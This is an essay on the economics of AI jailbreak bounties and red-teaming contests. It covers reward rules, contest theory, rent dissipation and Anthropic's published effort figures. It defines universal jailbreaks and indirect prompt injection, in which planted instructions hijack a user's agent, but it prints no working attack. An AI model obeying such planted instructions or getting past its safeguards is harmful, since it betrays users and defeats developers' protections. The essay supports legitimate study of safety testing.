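# Reward economics of bug bounties and jailbreak contests: effort, duplicated discoveries, rent dissipation and withheld exploits

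## How finders of AI vulnerabilities are paid, and why this is a contest

A bug bounty is a standing offer of money for reports of valid vulnerabilities. The organiser (the company or body that sets the rules and pays the prize) announces what it will accept and what it will pay. A researcher, here meaning anyone who searches for a vulnerability in the hope of reward, sends in a report. The organiser then checks whether the report is valid and new, a step called triage. Software companies have paid for reports of their own flaws this way since the 1990s. AI developers have adopted bug bounties, and added prize competitions, to learn how outsiders can get a model to do what its developer meant to prevent.

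Many people may be looking for the same weakness, and the organiser may pay only one of them. Economists call this a contest, a game in which rivals put in effort they can't recover, whether or not they win a prize. Contest theory, a branch of game theory, predicts how hard the rivals will work, how often they will find the same thing, and when a finder does better by not reporting a discovery. How well those predictions apply to AI depends on the rules of each scheme and on the nature of AI vulnerabilities.

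### What the researchers are looking for

OpenAI's bounty for conventional software flaws is a useful comparison because it works like a price list, with payments based on severity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), the company pays a base of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, and as much as $172,000 with bonuses. A high-quality report earns a multiplier because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate and fix the bug. These terms presuppose a specific bug that someone else can reproduce and an engineer can remove. Anthropic makes the same assumption in its own software bounty, which pays nothing for a report with too little detail to reproduce the issue.

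A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards, which include the refusals its developer has trained into it and often a separate classifier that screens inputs and outputs. Most jailbreaks are narrow and depend on the particular question or context. A universal jailbreak works across a whole set of forbidden questions. Claude Help Center's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) makes this distinction in similar terms. Organisers test for universality by fixing the questions in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), for example, required a single prompt to get answers to all five of its biological safety questions from a clean chat.

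AI agents, systems that browse the web or act on a user's behalf, are a related target. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that the agent will come across during its task (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). This attack hijacks the user's agent, so the user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Bounty rules often treat the two attacks quite differently.

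Failures of a safeguard are hard to price because a model usually produces its output partly by chance, so the same input can fail once and succeed minutes later. In a competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed, participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 of them, roughly one in thirty, succeeded. That ratio does not measure how reliable a working attack is, because it combines bad attacks with good ones that happened to fail. Because results vary, the organiser has to say how often an attack must work before it counts. When OpenAI (2026) launched its public Safety Bug Bounty, it required attacks that hijack an agent to work 50% of the time.

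Even a clear threshold leaves some luck in triage. Suppose the organiser tries each submitted attack ten times and accepts it if at least five attempts succeed. An attack that works 60% of the time would fail this test about one time in six, and one that works only 40% of the time would pass it more than a third of the time. More trials would reduce both errors but add work per report. Researchers therefore face some risk of going unpaid for reasons unrelated to rivals.

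Counting finds is harder still, because two differently worded prompts that both get past a safeguard may exploit one weakness or two, and nobody can tell which by reading them. With software, two reports that point to the same faulty line of code plainly describe one flaw. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warned that thousands of successful attacks may be rewordings of a few. (A red team attacks a system to test it.) Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* set out the scoring rules for the security company's 2025 contest in attacking agents. A participant scored once for breaking a given model on a given behaviour, and further methods for the same pair added nothing. This rule is easy to administer, but the resulting tally measures how many targets fell and is a poor measure of how many distinct weaknesses exist. Anthropic pays only for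 "novel" jailbreaks, which is closer to what a developer wants to know but leaves much more to the organiser's judgement.

Fixes are also less reliable for AI models than for ordinary software, where correcting a faulty line usually removes the flaw. Retraining a model on a collected set of attacks may block those attacks but miss similar ones, and Zorz reported research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. The value of a find to the organiser is therefore uncertain, because it depends on how much of the underlying weakness the find helps remove.

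### Why the search is a contest

A researcher starts searching for a vulnerability without knowing whether they will find one. They spend mostly time, plus money on any model access they have to buy. (Anthropic gives its participants a free version of the model for testing.) They can't recover the time or money if the search fails, so economists call this a sunk cost. Someone who tests the same model on a salary doesn't carry this risk, because the employer pays for their hours whatever they find.

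A contest requires both sunk costs and pay that depends on what other people do. Suppose, using invented figures, that a researcher is considering spending 40 hours, which they value at $50 each, looking for a universal jailbreak. The first finder wins $50,000, and the researcher estimates their own chance of finding one at 10%. With no rivals, the expected prize is $5,000 and the cost is $2,000, so the search is worth $3,000 on average. Now suppose that enough others are searching that, if the researcher does find a jailbreak, they will be first only one time in three. The expected prize falls to about $1,667 and the same 40 hours lose about $333 on average, even though the researcher is just as skilled and the safeguard is no stronger.

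This dependence is weaker where the organiser can pay more than one winner. Anthropic offers its reward for each novel universal jailbreak, so two researchers with different methods can both be paid. Researchers with the same method still compete, and they may not find out until one of them has submitted a duplicate, a valid report of a vulnerability that someone else has already reported.

Each researcher also has to choose how much effort to spend without seeing what the others spend. In a private programme they may not even know who the others are, since some companies, such as Anthropic, forbid participants to reveal each other's identity. Each has to guess what the others will do, knowing that the others are guessing too. Game theorists analyse such situations by looking for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each player, such that nobody could do better by changing only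 their own choice. In the example, if everyone expected a crowd and so didn't search, that would not be an equilibrium, because any one of them could expect to gain $3,000 by searching alone. Nor would it be an equilibrium if so many searched that each expected a loss, because any one of them would do better to stop.

It is unclear how far real researchers behave like this. The assumption seems safer for a standing programme, whose members come back and learn what the competition is like, than for a one-off event full of newcomers. People also search for reasons other than the prize. Kahn reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who just happened to be good at it, and Gray Swan has offered top performers fast-tracked job interviews. For anyone who enjoys the work or wants the job, the reward is greater than the cash prize. The effort required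 has also changed. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacks on agents demand much more technical expertise than attacks on chatbots did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to attempt them.

### Whom the organiser pays, and who learns of the find

A reward rule determines whom the organiser pays, and who learns what the researcher found and when. These are separate choices, but discussions of bounties tend to conflate them.

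The simplest payment rule is winner-take-all, under which the organiser pays only the first or best finder. In its programme for GPT-5.5, OpenAI promised $25,000 for the "first true universal jailbreak". The year before, its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same sum for the first universal jailbreak of its ChatGPT agent and $10,000 for the first team to succeed with several prompts. A contest can also include many such races at once. Gray Swan's *Ultimate Jailbreaking Arena* (2024) offered a separate bounty for the first to break each of 25 anonymised models, plus prizes for the ten people who broke the most.

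Those last prizes reward rank, which depends on the final score rather than on when a player makes a discovery. CrowdStrike, a security company, ran a challenge in August and September 2026 in which the highest score at the close of each of three rounds won. It subtracted the tokens (the units of text a model processes) used by each player's prompts from that player's points, so heavy trial and error lowered the score as well as taking time. A ranking can also reward speed. MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes a Microsoft competition on prompt injection in which teams earned bonus points for solving a level early and for solving levels that few others solved. Rivals therefore affected both a team's rank and how many points each of its solutions earned.

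An organiser may instead pay several finders, for instance by dividing a fixed pool among everyone who succeeds, as Gray Swan did with part of its 2025 prize money. Finders still compete, because each success reduces what the others earn. The competition ends only if the organiser pays a set fee for every valid report, including duplicates, but then it cannot know the total cost in advance.

The organiser's other choice is who sees the submissions, and when. It may keep them all to itself, and both OpenAI and Anthropic require participants in their private programmes to sign non-disclosure agreements. It may release the methods later. Gray Swan's 2025 rules required participants to keep their successful attacks private until 30 days after the event. It may also publish the results, and *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) released the data from Microsoft's competition as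 an open dataset. An organiser could even show submissions to rivals while the contest is still running. Open disclosure here means any rule that publishes submitted methods to rivals or to everyone. The date matters a great deal, because a method published after the closing day cannot help anybody win that contest, though it may well help them in the next one.

Neither choice settles the other. An organiser can pay a single winner and publish everything, or pay every finder and publish nothing.

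### Four current schemes

OpenAI runs separate programmes for jailbreaks and for most other safety problems. The jailbreak programme is private and deals with biology. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) made its time-limited bounty for GPT-5.5 ongoing, starting with GPT-5.6, and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The earlier terms reserved the main prize for the first finder. The July announcement does not repeat that condition, so it is unclear whether a second, different universal jailbreak would earn the full sum.

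OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, launched on March 25, 2026, excludes jailbreaks. It covers outside text that hijacks a user's agent into taking a harmful action or leaking sensitive information, and agents that perform disallowed actions at scale on OpenAI's own website. Other harmful actions by an agent qualify if the harm is plausible and material. The programme also covers leaks of proprietary information, including information about the model's reasoning, and ways to get around account restrictions and bans. It excludes attacks that only produce rude language or facts that a search engine would find. OpenAI may pay case by case for flaws outside its list if they create a direct path to user harm and can be fixed with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". That condition may explain why jailbreaks are excluded, since they often have no discrete fix, though OpenAI does not say so.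 Someone who finds a jailbreak but is not in the private programme can apply to join it or hope for a case-by-case payment.

Anthropic's jailbreak programme began as invitation-only rounds. Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for novel universal jailbreaks of a safeguard it had not yet released, and later raised the maximum to $25,000 for another unreleased system. The programme is now continuous and open to applications, and it pays up to $35,000 depending on how detailed and accurate the extracted answers are.

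Gray Swan sells testing to AI developers and runs the Arena, a platform where the public competes for prizes. It relaunched the Arena on October 20, 2026 with a $300,000 challenge, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI provided the money, and that new scenarios would appear weekly through November 2. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for vetted participants, according to Kahn.

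| Scheme | What earns money | Whom the organiser pays | Who learns of the find | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program (private, July 2026) | A universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed biosafety challenge | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak; smaller awards for partial success at OpenAI's discretion | OpenAI, under a non-disclosure agreement | OpenAI |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (public, March 2026) | Hijacked or harmful agents, proprietary leaks, evasion of account controls; no jailbreaks | Finders of issues within scope, others case by case; no amounts in the announcement | OpenAI; no rule on publication in the announcement | OpenAI |
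| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty (by application, March 2026) | Novel universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Up to $35,000 for each one, on a sliding scale | Anthropic, which may publish; participants need its consent | Claude Help Center |
| Gray Swan Arena (public, relaunched October 2026) | Indirect prompt injections against AI agents | Winners share $300,000; the 2025 challenge mixed rankings, a shared pool and first-finder bounties | Under the 2025 rules, methods stayed private until 30 days after the end | Gray Swan, Kahn, Gray Swan |

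Contest models relate rules like these to four quantities. Effort is the time and money that researchers put into the search. Coverage is the probability that at least one of them finds a vulnerability that exists, and it is what the organiser pays for. Duplicates are repeat reports of the same vulnerability, which the organiser has to triage and which usually earn their senders nothing. Withholding means that a finder keeps back a working exploit that they could report now, perhaps because a larger prize may be offered later. Meanwhile, the safeguard has a hole that the finder knows how to use and the organiser does not know about.

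## How much effort a single prize draws out: Tullock and all-pay contests

Suppose an organiser offers a single prize, V, and a fixed number of researchers, n, compete for it. Economists mainly use two models to work out how much effort the researchers will put in, and the models differ in how effort determines the winner. In a Tullock contest, more effort raises a researcher's chance of winning but never guarantees a win. In an all-pay contest, the researcher who puts in the most effort wins.

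Both models express effort in money, so an hour counts as whatever it is worth to the researcher. They assume that the rivals know V and n and are risk-neutral, meaning that each cares only about average profit. They also assume that somebody always wins the prize, which can fail in jailbreak contests because a safeguard may hold against everyone.

### Effort that buys a better chance

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed his model in *Efficient Rent Seeking*, first published in 1980 and reprinted as Tullock (2008). His rivals were bidding for a political favour, but the mathematics is the same for researchers looking for a jailbreak. If researcher i spends xᵢ, their chance of winning is

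xᵢ^r / (x₁^r + x₂^r + … + xₙ^r)

The exponent r sets how strongly extra effort improves the odds. With r = 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each dollar of effort buys one ticket.

The researcher's expected profit is V times this chance, minus xᵢ. They will keep adding effort while another dollar raises the expected prize by more than a dollar, and stop when it raises it by exactly one. Call the sum of the rivals' terms A, so that the chance of winning is xᵢ^r / (xᵢ^r + A). Differentiating gives the stopping point, or first-order condition:

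V × r × xᵢ^(r−1) × A / (xᵢ^r + A)² = 1

Because the rivals are alike, we can look for an equilibrium in which they all spend the same amount, x. Then A is (n − 1)x^r and the denominator is n²x^(2r). Most of the powers of x cancel, leaving rV(n − 1) / (n²x) = 1, and so

x = r(n − 1)V / n²

Total effort is n times this, or r(n − 1)V/n. Rent dissipation, the total cost of effort as a share of the prize, is therefore r(n − 1)/n.

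With a $20,000 prize and r = 1, two rivals each put in $5,000 of effort, or 100 hours if they value an hour at $50. Each wins half the time, so expected winnings are $10,000 each, expected profit is $5,000, and dissipation is 50%. With ten rivals, each puts in only $1,800, but the total rises to $18,000, or 90% of the prize, and expected profit falls to $200 each. If a public contest draws 339 people, each puts in about $59, a little over an hour's work. Dissipation is then 99.7%, and expected profit is 17 cents each. Going from two rivals to ten adds $8,000 of total effort, while the next 329 people add less than $2,000.

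In the model, effort is also proportional to the prize. For OpenAI's doubling of its reward for a universal jailbreak, the model predicts that the same group of researchers would put in twice the effort, which would use up the same share of the prize as before.

Tullock objected to the assumption, common among earlier writers, that rivals compete away the entire prize, because average and marginal cost can differ. In the two-person example, each person spends $5,000 for an expected prize of $10,000, leaving an expected profit of $5,000. The last dollar each person spends adds only one dollar of expected prize, but the average dollar brings in two.

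The formula fails when r exceeds n/(n − 1), because each researcher's expected profit at the common level of effort, V/n − r(n − 1)V/n², is then negative. That limit is 2 for two rivals, about 1.11 for ten and about 1.003 for 339. With two rivals and r = 3, the formula gives $15,000 of effort each, or 150% of the prize in total, and each would lose $5,000 on average. Either would do better to quit, but the other could then win with almost no effort, which would give the quitter a reason to come back.

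Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, proved that when r exceeds 2, two rivals have an equilibrium in which each randomises their effort and the total, on average, never exceeds the prize. They also revisited a laboratory experiment by Millner and Pratt in which people competed for $8. With r = 1, participants spent $2.24 each on average, compared with the $2 the formula predicts, so they used up 56% of the prize instead of 50%. Risk aversion may explain the gap. With r = 3, they used up 84%, far below the 150% that Millner and Pratt had taken to be the theory's prediction.

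### When the most effort wins for certain

As r grows without limit, the Tullock contest turns into an all-pay contest, where even the smallest lead in effort decides the winner. The rivals cannot settle on fixed amounts. Suppose two researchers each plan to spend $5,000 competing for a $20,000 prize. They will tie, so each expects a profit of $5,000. Either could instead spend $5,001, win for certain and make a profit of $14,999.

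Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, showed that every other set of fixed amounts fails too. Anyone who plans to spend something, but less than the highest amount, will lose and would do better to spend nothing. A lone spender could spend less and still win. If several people tie for the highest amount, any of them gains by adding a dollar. If nobody spends anything, a dollar wins the prize. The contest therefore has no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning strategies that pick one amount for certain.

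An equilibrium does exist if the rivals randomise. Let F(x) be the probability that a researcher spends x or less, and suppose everyone follows the same F. Someone who spends x beats all n − 1 rivals with probability F(x)^(n−1), so their expected profit is

F(x)^(n−1) × V − x

Nobody would use an amount that earned less than another available amount, so every amount in use must earn the same profit. Those amounts reach down to zero, where a researcher spends nothing and wins nothing. The common profit is therefore zero, which means that F(x)^(n−1) = x/V, or

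F(x) = (x/V)^(1/(n−1)), for x between 0 and V

Integrating gives average spending of V/n per person, or V in total. The same total follows without integrating, because someone always wins V and the rivals' expected profits sum to zero. Dissipation is therefore 100% for any n of two or more.

Individual spending varies widely around the average. With two rivals, each is equally likely to spend any amount between $0 and $20,000. With ten, half the researchers spend less than $39, while one in ten spends more than about $7,700. With 339, only about ten spend a dollar or more.

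| Rivals for $20,000 | Tullock (r = 1): effort each | Tullock: total | All-pay: average effort each | All-pay: median effort | All-pay: expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 10 | $1,800 | $18,000 | $2,000 | $39 | $20,000 |
| 339 | $59 | $19,941 | $59 | almost nothing | $20,000 |

In a large contest, the two models predict nearly the same total effort but differ in who supplies it. In Tullock's model, hundreds of people each try for an hour, while in the all-pay model a handful make serious attempts and the rest do little more than enter.

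The randomness represents rivals' inability to predict how hard any one researcher will work; researchers don't literally choose their effort at random. If someone's effort were predictable, a rival could beat them by working slightly harder. Hillman and Samet noted that experiments with this rule had produced results "all over the board", as randomised effort would.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, found that a contest between three or more equal rivals has infinitely many equilibria. In some of them, certain rivals usually or always make no effort, but expected total effort equals the prize value V in every equilibrium.

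The rivals' total spending equals V only on average, and in any single contest it can exceed the value of the prize. According to *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* (Baye, de Vries and Kovenock, 1999), this happens half the time with two rivals and 44% of the time with very many. If researchers together spent $30,000 chasing a $20,000 prize, that would not show that any of them had miscalculated.

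Hillman and Samet identified two conditions that lower total effort. Risk-averse contestants spend less on an uncertain prize, and a minimum outlay, c, below which an attempt cannot succeed, means that sometimes nobody tries. If c is $2,000, nobody tries 1% of the time with two contestants and about 8% of the time with ten, because each person in a larger group is more likely to leave the search to others. Expected total effort for the $20,000 prize therefore drops to $19,800 with two contestants and about $18,450 with ten.

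Overconfidence can raise or lower effort. In *Overconfidence in Tullock contests*, Sekeris (2025) modelled contestants who overestimate what their effort achieves. More overconfidence raises everyone's effort when it is slight relative to the number of rivals, and total effort can then exceed the value of the prize, even on average. When overconfidence is large relative to the number of rivals, more of it lowers effort, perhaps because contestants who think they are far ahead see little need for more effort.

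### Luck, skill and hours in jailbreaking

The right model for a jailbreak contest depends on how reliably the harder worker wins. In a Tullock contest between two rivals, one who puts in twice as much effort as the other wins about 59% of the time with r = 0.5, about 67% with r = 1, and 80% with r = 2. At r = 0 effort makes no difference, and in an all-pay contest the harder worker always wins.

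A race to be first corresponds to r = 1 if every hour of search has the same small chance of producing a jailbreak, no matter who is searching or how long they have been at it. Each researcher's chance of winning is then their share of the total hours worked per week, as in Tullock's formula. A researcher who works twice as many hours a week as a rival is twice as likely as that rival to win.

Real searches depart from this in both directions. Trying the best ideas first lowers r, because later hours are then worth less than earlier ones. Learning how a safeguard behaves along the way raises r by making later hours worth more. Randomness in the model's output and in triage also weakens the link between effort and reward. Fredrikson's remark that attacks on agents now take much more technical expertise may point to a higher r, but since expertise isn't the same as effort, it could equally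 mean that a few people get far more out of an hour than everyone else, while the winner among them still depends on luck.

A prize for the most successes rewards sustained work more reliably than a bounty on a single target, because someone can break one model by luck but is unlikely to break 25 that way. Gray Swan's rankings and CrowdStrike's highest-score rule therefore look closer to an all-pay contest than OpenAI's prize for a first universal jailbreak does. This is a guess from the rules, and estimating r properly would require records of how long both winners and losers searched.

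Uncertainty about r matters most when r might be low. At r = 0.5, dissipation is 25% with two rivals and never exceeds 50% however many join, so researchers as a group keep at least half the prize. Above 1, the exact value soon stops mattering, since ten rivals dissipate 90% of the prize at r = 1 and all of it at r = 1.11. Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, proved that contests of many forms have an equilibrium with complete dissipation, provided that the rules treat everyone alike and the chance of winning responds strongly enough to effort. The whole prize can therefore go on effort even if the harder worker doesn't always win.

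### Why a known star discourages others

Now suppose the two rivals value the prize differently, at v₁ and v₂, with v₁ the larger. Baye and colleagues pointed out that the same mathematics covers differences in ability, because a prize is worth more effort to someone who achieves more per hour.

In an all-pay contest the weaker rival will never spend more than v₂. The stronger one could therefore spend just over v₂, win for certain and keep v₁ − v₂. That is also the stronger rival's average profit in equilibrium, while the weaker one makes nothing. The stronger rival spreads their effort evenly between 0 and v₂, which averages v₂/2. The weaker one stays out with probability 1 − v₂/v₁ and otherwise spreads their effort over the same range, which averages (v₂/2) × (v₂/v₁). Adding the two gives expected total effort of

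(v₂/2)(1 + v₂/v₁)

Suppose a star achieves in one hour what an ordinary researcher achieves in two, so that each unit of effort costs the star $1 and the ordinary researcher $2. To win a $20,000 prize, the star would then supply at most 20,000 units and the ordinary researcher at most 10,000. Two ordinary researchers competing supply 10,000 units in total. If a star replaces one of them, the formula gives 5,000 × 1.5, or 7,500 units, so the organiser gets a quarter less searching despite having a much better searcher.

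This happens because the ordinary researcher now stays out half the time, so the star can win with less effort. The star wins 75% of these contests while supplying only 5,000 units on average, no more than the ordinary researcher they replaced. The larger of the two efforts also falls, from an average of about 6,700 units to about 5,800, so an organiser who cares only about the most thorough search loses too. If both researchers were stars, they would together supply 20,000 units on average.

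Adding more ordinary researchers doesn't solve the problem. If the rivals all differ in strength, only the two strongest ever make any effort. If several ordinary researchers are equally strong, more than one may take part, but total effort is then slightly lower than when just one of them faces the star. *Politically contestable rents and transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) used this kind of discouragement to explain why few people compete for some valuable political prizes and why they spend little on them.

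Luck makes the effect much weaker. In a Tullock contest with r = 1 and two unequal rivals, total effort is v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂). Two ordinary researchers together supply 5,000 units, and replacing one with the star raises the total to about 6,700. The ordinary researcher still cuts back, but only from 2,500 units to about 2,200, because they have a one-in-three chance of winning. Dari-Mattiacci (2013) examined such contests when the rivals differ in several ways at once, including ability and how much they want the prize.

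These results also assume that researchers know one another's ability, which a leaderboard or a list of past winners helps them learn. When researchers know only their own ability, some of the predictions can reverse. Anthropic's rule against participants revealing each other's identity may therefore keep some ordinary researchers searching by hiding the presence of a star, although Anthropic presumably adopted it for other reasons.

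### Profit competed away, and effort wasted

Economists use "dissipation" to mean either that rivals spend the value of a prize in pursuing it or that their effort is wasted. The formulas above show only how much they spend relative to the prize. If they spend as much as the prize is worth, researchers as a group make no profit, but it doesn't follow that their effort was wasted.

The claim about waste comes from Tullock's work on monopoly in the 1960s. The introduction to *The Rent-Seeking Society*, a volume of his papers, sets out the reasoning. A firm that gains a monopoly earns unusually high profits, and economists had treated these as money moving from customers to owners, which costs society nothing by itself. Tullock replied that firms would spend resources lobbying for the monopoly. If they spent as much as it was worth, the whole profit should count as a loss. Applied to any prize,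 the argument has four premises:

1. The prize only moves money from one party to another, so awarding it creates nothing.
2. The rivals' efforts together cost as much as the prize.
3. The same time and money would have produced something of equal value elsewhere.
4. The effort produces nothing except a winner.

If all four premises hold, society loses V each time an organiser pays out V. The premise about the transfer holds for a jailbreak bounty, because $20,000 moves from the organiser's account to the finder's.

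Whether the rivals' combined effort costs as much as the prize depends on r, n and how evenly matched they are. Two equal researchers in a raffle-like contest together spend only half the prize. In the all-pay example with the star, the two sides spend $5,000 each, which together is also half the prize. A posted prize also doesn't show that anyone competed. Hillman and Samet acknowledged a similar objection by the economist Franklin Fisher, who argued that someone may be earning a rent that nobody else could contest.

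The premise that entrants' time has valuable alternative uses is reasonable for a professional who turns down paid security work to enter, but less so for a hobbyist who would otherwise have played a video game. An hour of searching is less of a sacrifice for people who enjoy it, so multiplying their hours by a professional's wage overstates what they gave up.

The argument's weakest assumption is that effort produces only a winner. This is plausible for lobbying, where the government may have had no use for the lobbyists' work, but an organiser offers a bounty because it wants people to search. If ten researchers together spend $18,000 pursuing a $20,000 prize, an economist who studies lobbying would count 90% of the prize as wasted, but the organiser gets $18,000 of testing for at most $20,000. High dissipation makes a contest cheap for the organiser and correspondingly bad for the researchers.

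In an example about lobbying, Baye and colleagues allowed for useful effort by counting only a fraction of the spending as waste. For a bounty, that fraction depends on what the search accomplishes. Suppose learning about a jailbreak is worth $100,000 to the organiser. If $18,000 of search raises the chance of a find by more than 18 percentage points, it is worth its cost even if it accomplishes nothing else. If it raises the chance by five points, the expected benefit is $5,000, and the other $13,000 is wasted unless the search was useful in some other way.

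A search that is worthwhile overall can still include wasteful hours. In Tullock's model somebody always wins, so an extra hour improves one researcher's chance only by reducing everyone else's. The researcher counts taking the prize from a rival as a gain, but the organiser benefits only if the extra hour makes a discovery more likely or brings it sooner.

Low dissipation also does not show that a contest was efficient. *Rent dissipation and efficiency in a contest with asymmetric valuations* proposes measuring efficiency as the share of the greatest possible benefit that a contest captures, taking into account who is expected to win. This measure and dissipation can rank contests in opposite orders. They could diverge even more in jailbreak contests, because a contest that discourages everyone has little dissipation but also produces few discoveries.

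### What a failed search is worth

Most people who enter a jailbreak contest find nothing that pays, and in a large contest they account for most of the hours spent, even when somebody succeeds. Their work still has value because each failed attempt is a test that the safeguard passed, and the organiser can calculate how much information it provides.

Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, modelled a crowd looking for something hidden, with bug bounties as one of their examples. Unlike the models above, theirs lets people choose only whether to search, not how hard. If s people search and each independently has a probability q of finding a vulnerability that exists, they will all miss it with probability (1 − q)^s. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns this into a measure of reassurance. If the organiser began with a probability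 p that a universal jailbreak existed, then after s failures the probability is

p(1 − q)^s / (p(1 − q)^s + 1 − p)

Suppose the organiser starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a jailbreak exists, and each searcher has a 10% chance of finding it if it does. After ten searchers fail, the probability that one exists falls to about 26%, and after thirty to about 4%. A developer deciding whether to release a model might well act differently at 4% than at 50%, in which case the losers' hours were worth something. If nothing the organiser could learn would change its decision, the failures have little practical value.

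The result is very sensitive to q, which nobody knows. If each searcher's chance was only 1%, thirty failures lower the probability from 50% to 43%. When nobody finds anything, an organiser cannot tell from outside whether the crowd was weak or strong, and will be far too confident if it mistakes a weak crowd for a strong one.

The contest models matter here too, because q depends on effort. With r = 1 and a $20,000 prize, ten rivals put in a total of 360 hours and 339 rivals put in about 400. If every hour has the same chance of success, failure by either group is about equally strong evidence that the safeguard works. If a universal jailbreak takes a week of preparation, 339 failed attempts of an hour each provide almost no evidence, while ten failed attempts of 36 hours each provide a good deal. In the all-pay version, all but about ten of the 339 rivals put in less than a dollar's worth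 of effort, and counting those people as failed searches would greatly overstate how well the safeguard had held up.

The formula also holds only if the searches are independent. If thirty people try the same well-known methods, their failures together may be little more informative than one. With q at 10%, a single failure lowers the organiser's estimate only from 50% to 47%. The evidence also becomes outdated, because new methods may defeat a safeguard that resisted earlier ones, and the developer may change the model.

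To use any of this, the organiser has to know that people searched and failed. If the platform records attempts, as in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the organiser can estimate how many people tried seriously and what they tried. If a standing bounty receives only reports of success, six months without a report could mean that many capable people searched and found nothing, that nobody thought the prize worth pursuing, or that someone found a jailbreak and withheld it.

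## What measured effort and prices show

Anthropic has published the rewards it offered and paid in two of its jailbreak contests, along with estimates of the hours people spent on them. These figures allow a rough test of the prediction that rivals' combined effort will cost them, on average, no more than the prize. The other main prediction, that effort rises in proportion to the prize, is harder to test on jailbreaks, but software bounties provide some evidence.

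### The public challenge of February 2025

From February 3 to February 10, 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by new classifiers. To finish, participants had to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part, exchanging more than 300,000 messages and spending a total of about 3,700 hours. Nobody finished in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

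Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Different participants won the two prizes. Anthropic then chose to pay the other two finishers too, bringing the total to $55,000 for four teams, according to *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, a bounty platform and Anthropic's partner in the challenge.

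The posted prizes come to $8.11 per hour of effort, and the total Anthropic paid comes to $14.86. The lower figure is the right one for testing the models, because Anthropic had not promised the other $25,000 when people were deciding how long to search. At $50 an hour, the value assumed in the earlier examples, 3,700 hours cost $185,000, about six times the posted prizes and more than three times what Anthropic paid. In Tullock's model with r = 1, 339 rivals for a single $30,000 prize would together spend just under $30,000, or less than two hours each, compared with the actual average of nearly eleven hours.

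The all-pay model allows total effort to exceed the prize in a particular contest, but an excess this large is very unlikely. With very many rivals, the chance that their total effort reaches six times the prize is below one in 100,000.

Most of the gaps in the published figures suggest that total effort was even higher. Jan Leike of Anthropic gave the same estimates, about 3,700 hours and 300,000 messages, on February 9 (The Decoder, 2025), so the final account may leave out the last day's work. The figures imply about 81 messages an hour, or one every 44 seconds. Few people could read replies and think of new attempts at that pace, so either some participants automated their attempts or the estimate of hours is too low. Anthropic's graph shows all 339 people passing the first question, which suggests that the count omits anyone who gave up before that. Adding them would hardly change the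 predicted total, because in the model the effort of 339 people is already worth almost the whole prize.

Some of the effort came before the prizes, which Anthropic announced on February 5, two days after the challenge opened. If participants spread their hours evenly over the week, they worked more than 1,000 hours before the announcement. At $50 an hour, the remaining 2,600 or so hours would have cost about $132,000, still more than four times the posted prizes.

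### The earlier invited programme

Anthropic had already run a two-month private programme, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. The paper counts 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked by the classifiers. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of ten forbidden questions the method got the model to answer, but nobody found a universal jailbreak.

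Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering a survey. The paper's main estimate of effort is 4,720 hours, so Anthropic paid about $20 an hour. News coverage implied a rate of $5 an hour by setting the $15,000 beside roughly 3,000 hours of testing, which is misleading because it leaves out payments for partial success and uses a lower estimate of effort. At $50 an hour, the effort was worth $236,000, or two and a half times the payout.

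| | Invited programme | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Hours per participant | 26 | 11 |
| Reward offered | Up to $15,000 per report, by number of questions answered | $10,000 and $20,000, each for the first to qualify |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Paid per hour | $20.13 | $14.86 |
| Cost of effort at $50 an hour, as a multiple of the sum paid | 2.5 | 3.4 |

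People in the invited programme each put in more than twice as many hours, but this does not show that paying for partial success increases effort, because they also had two months instead of a week and Anthropic had selected them for effort, skill and ethics. The programme is also not a direct test of the single-prize formulas, because the total reward depended on what people found.

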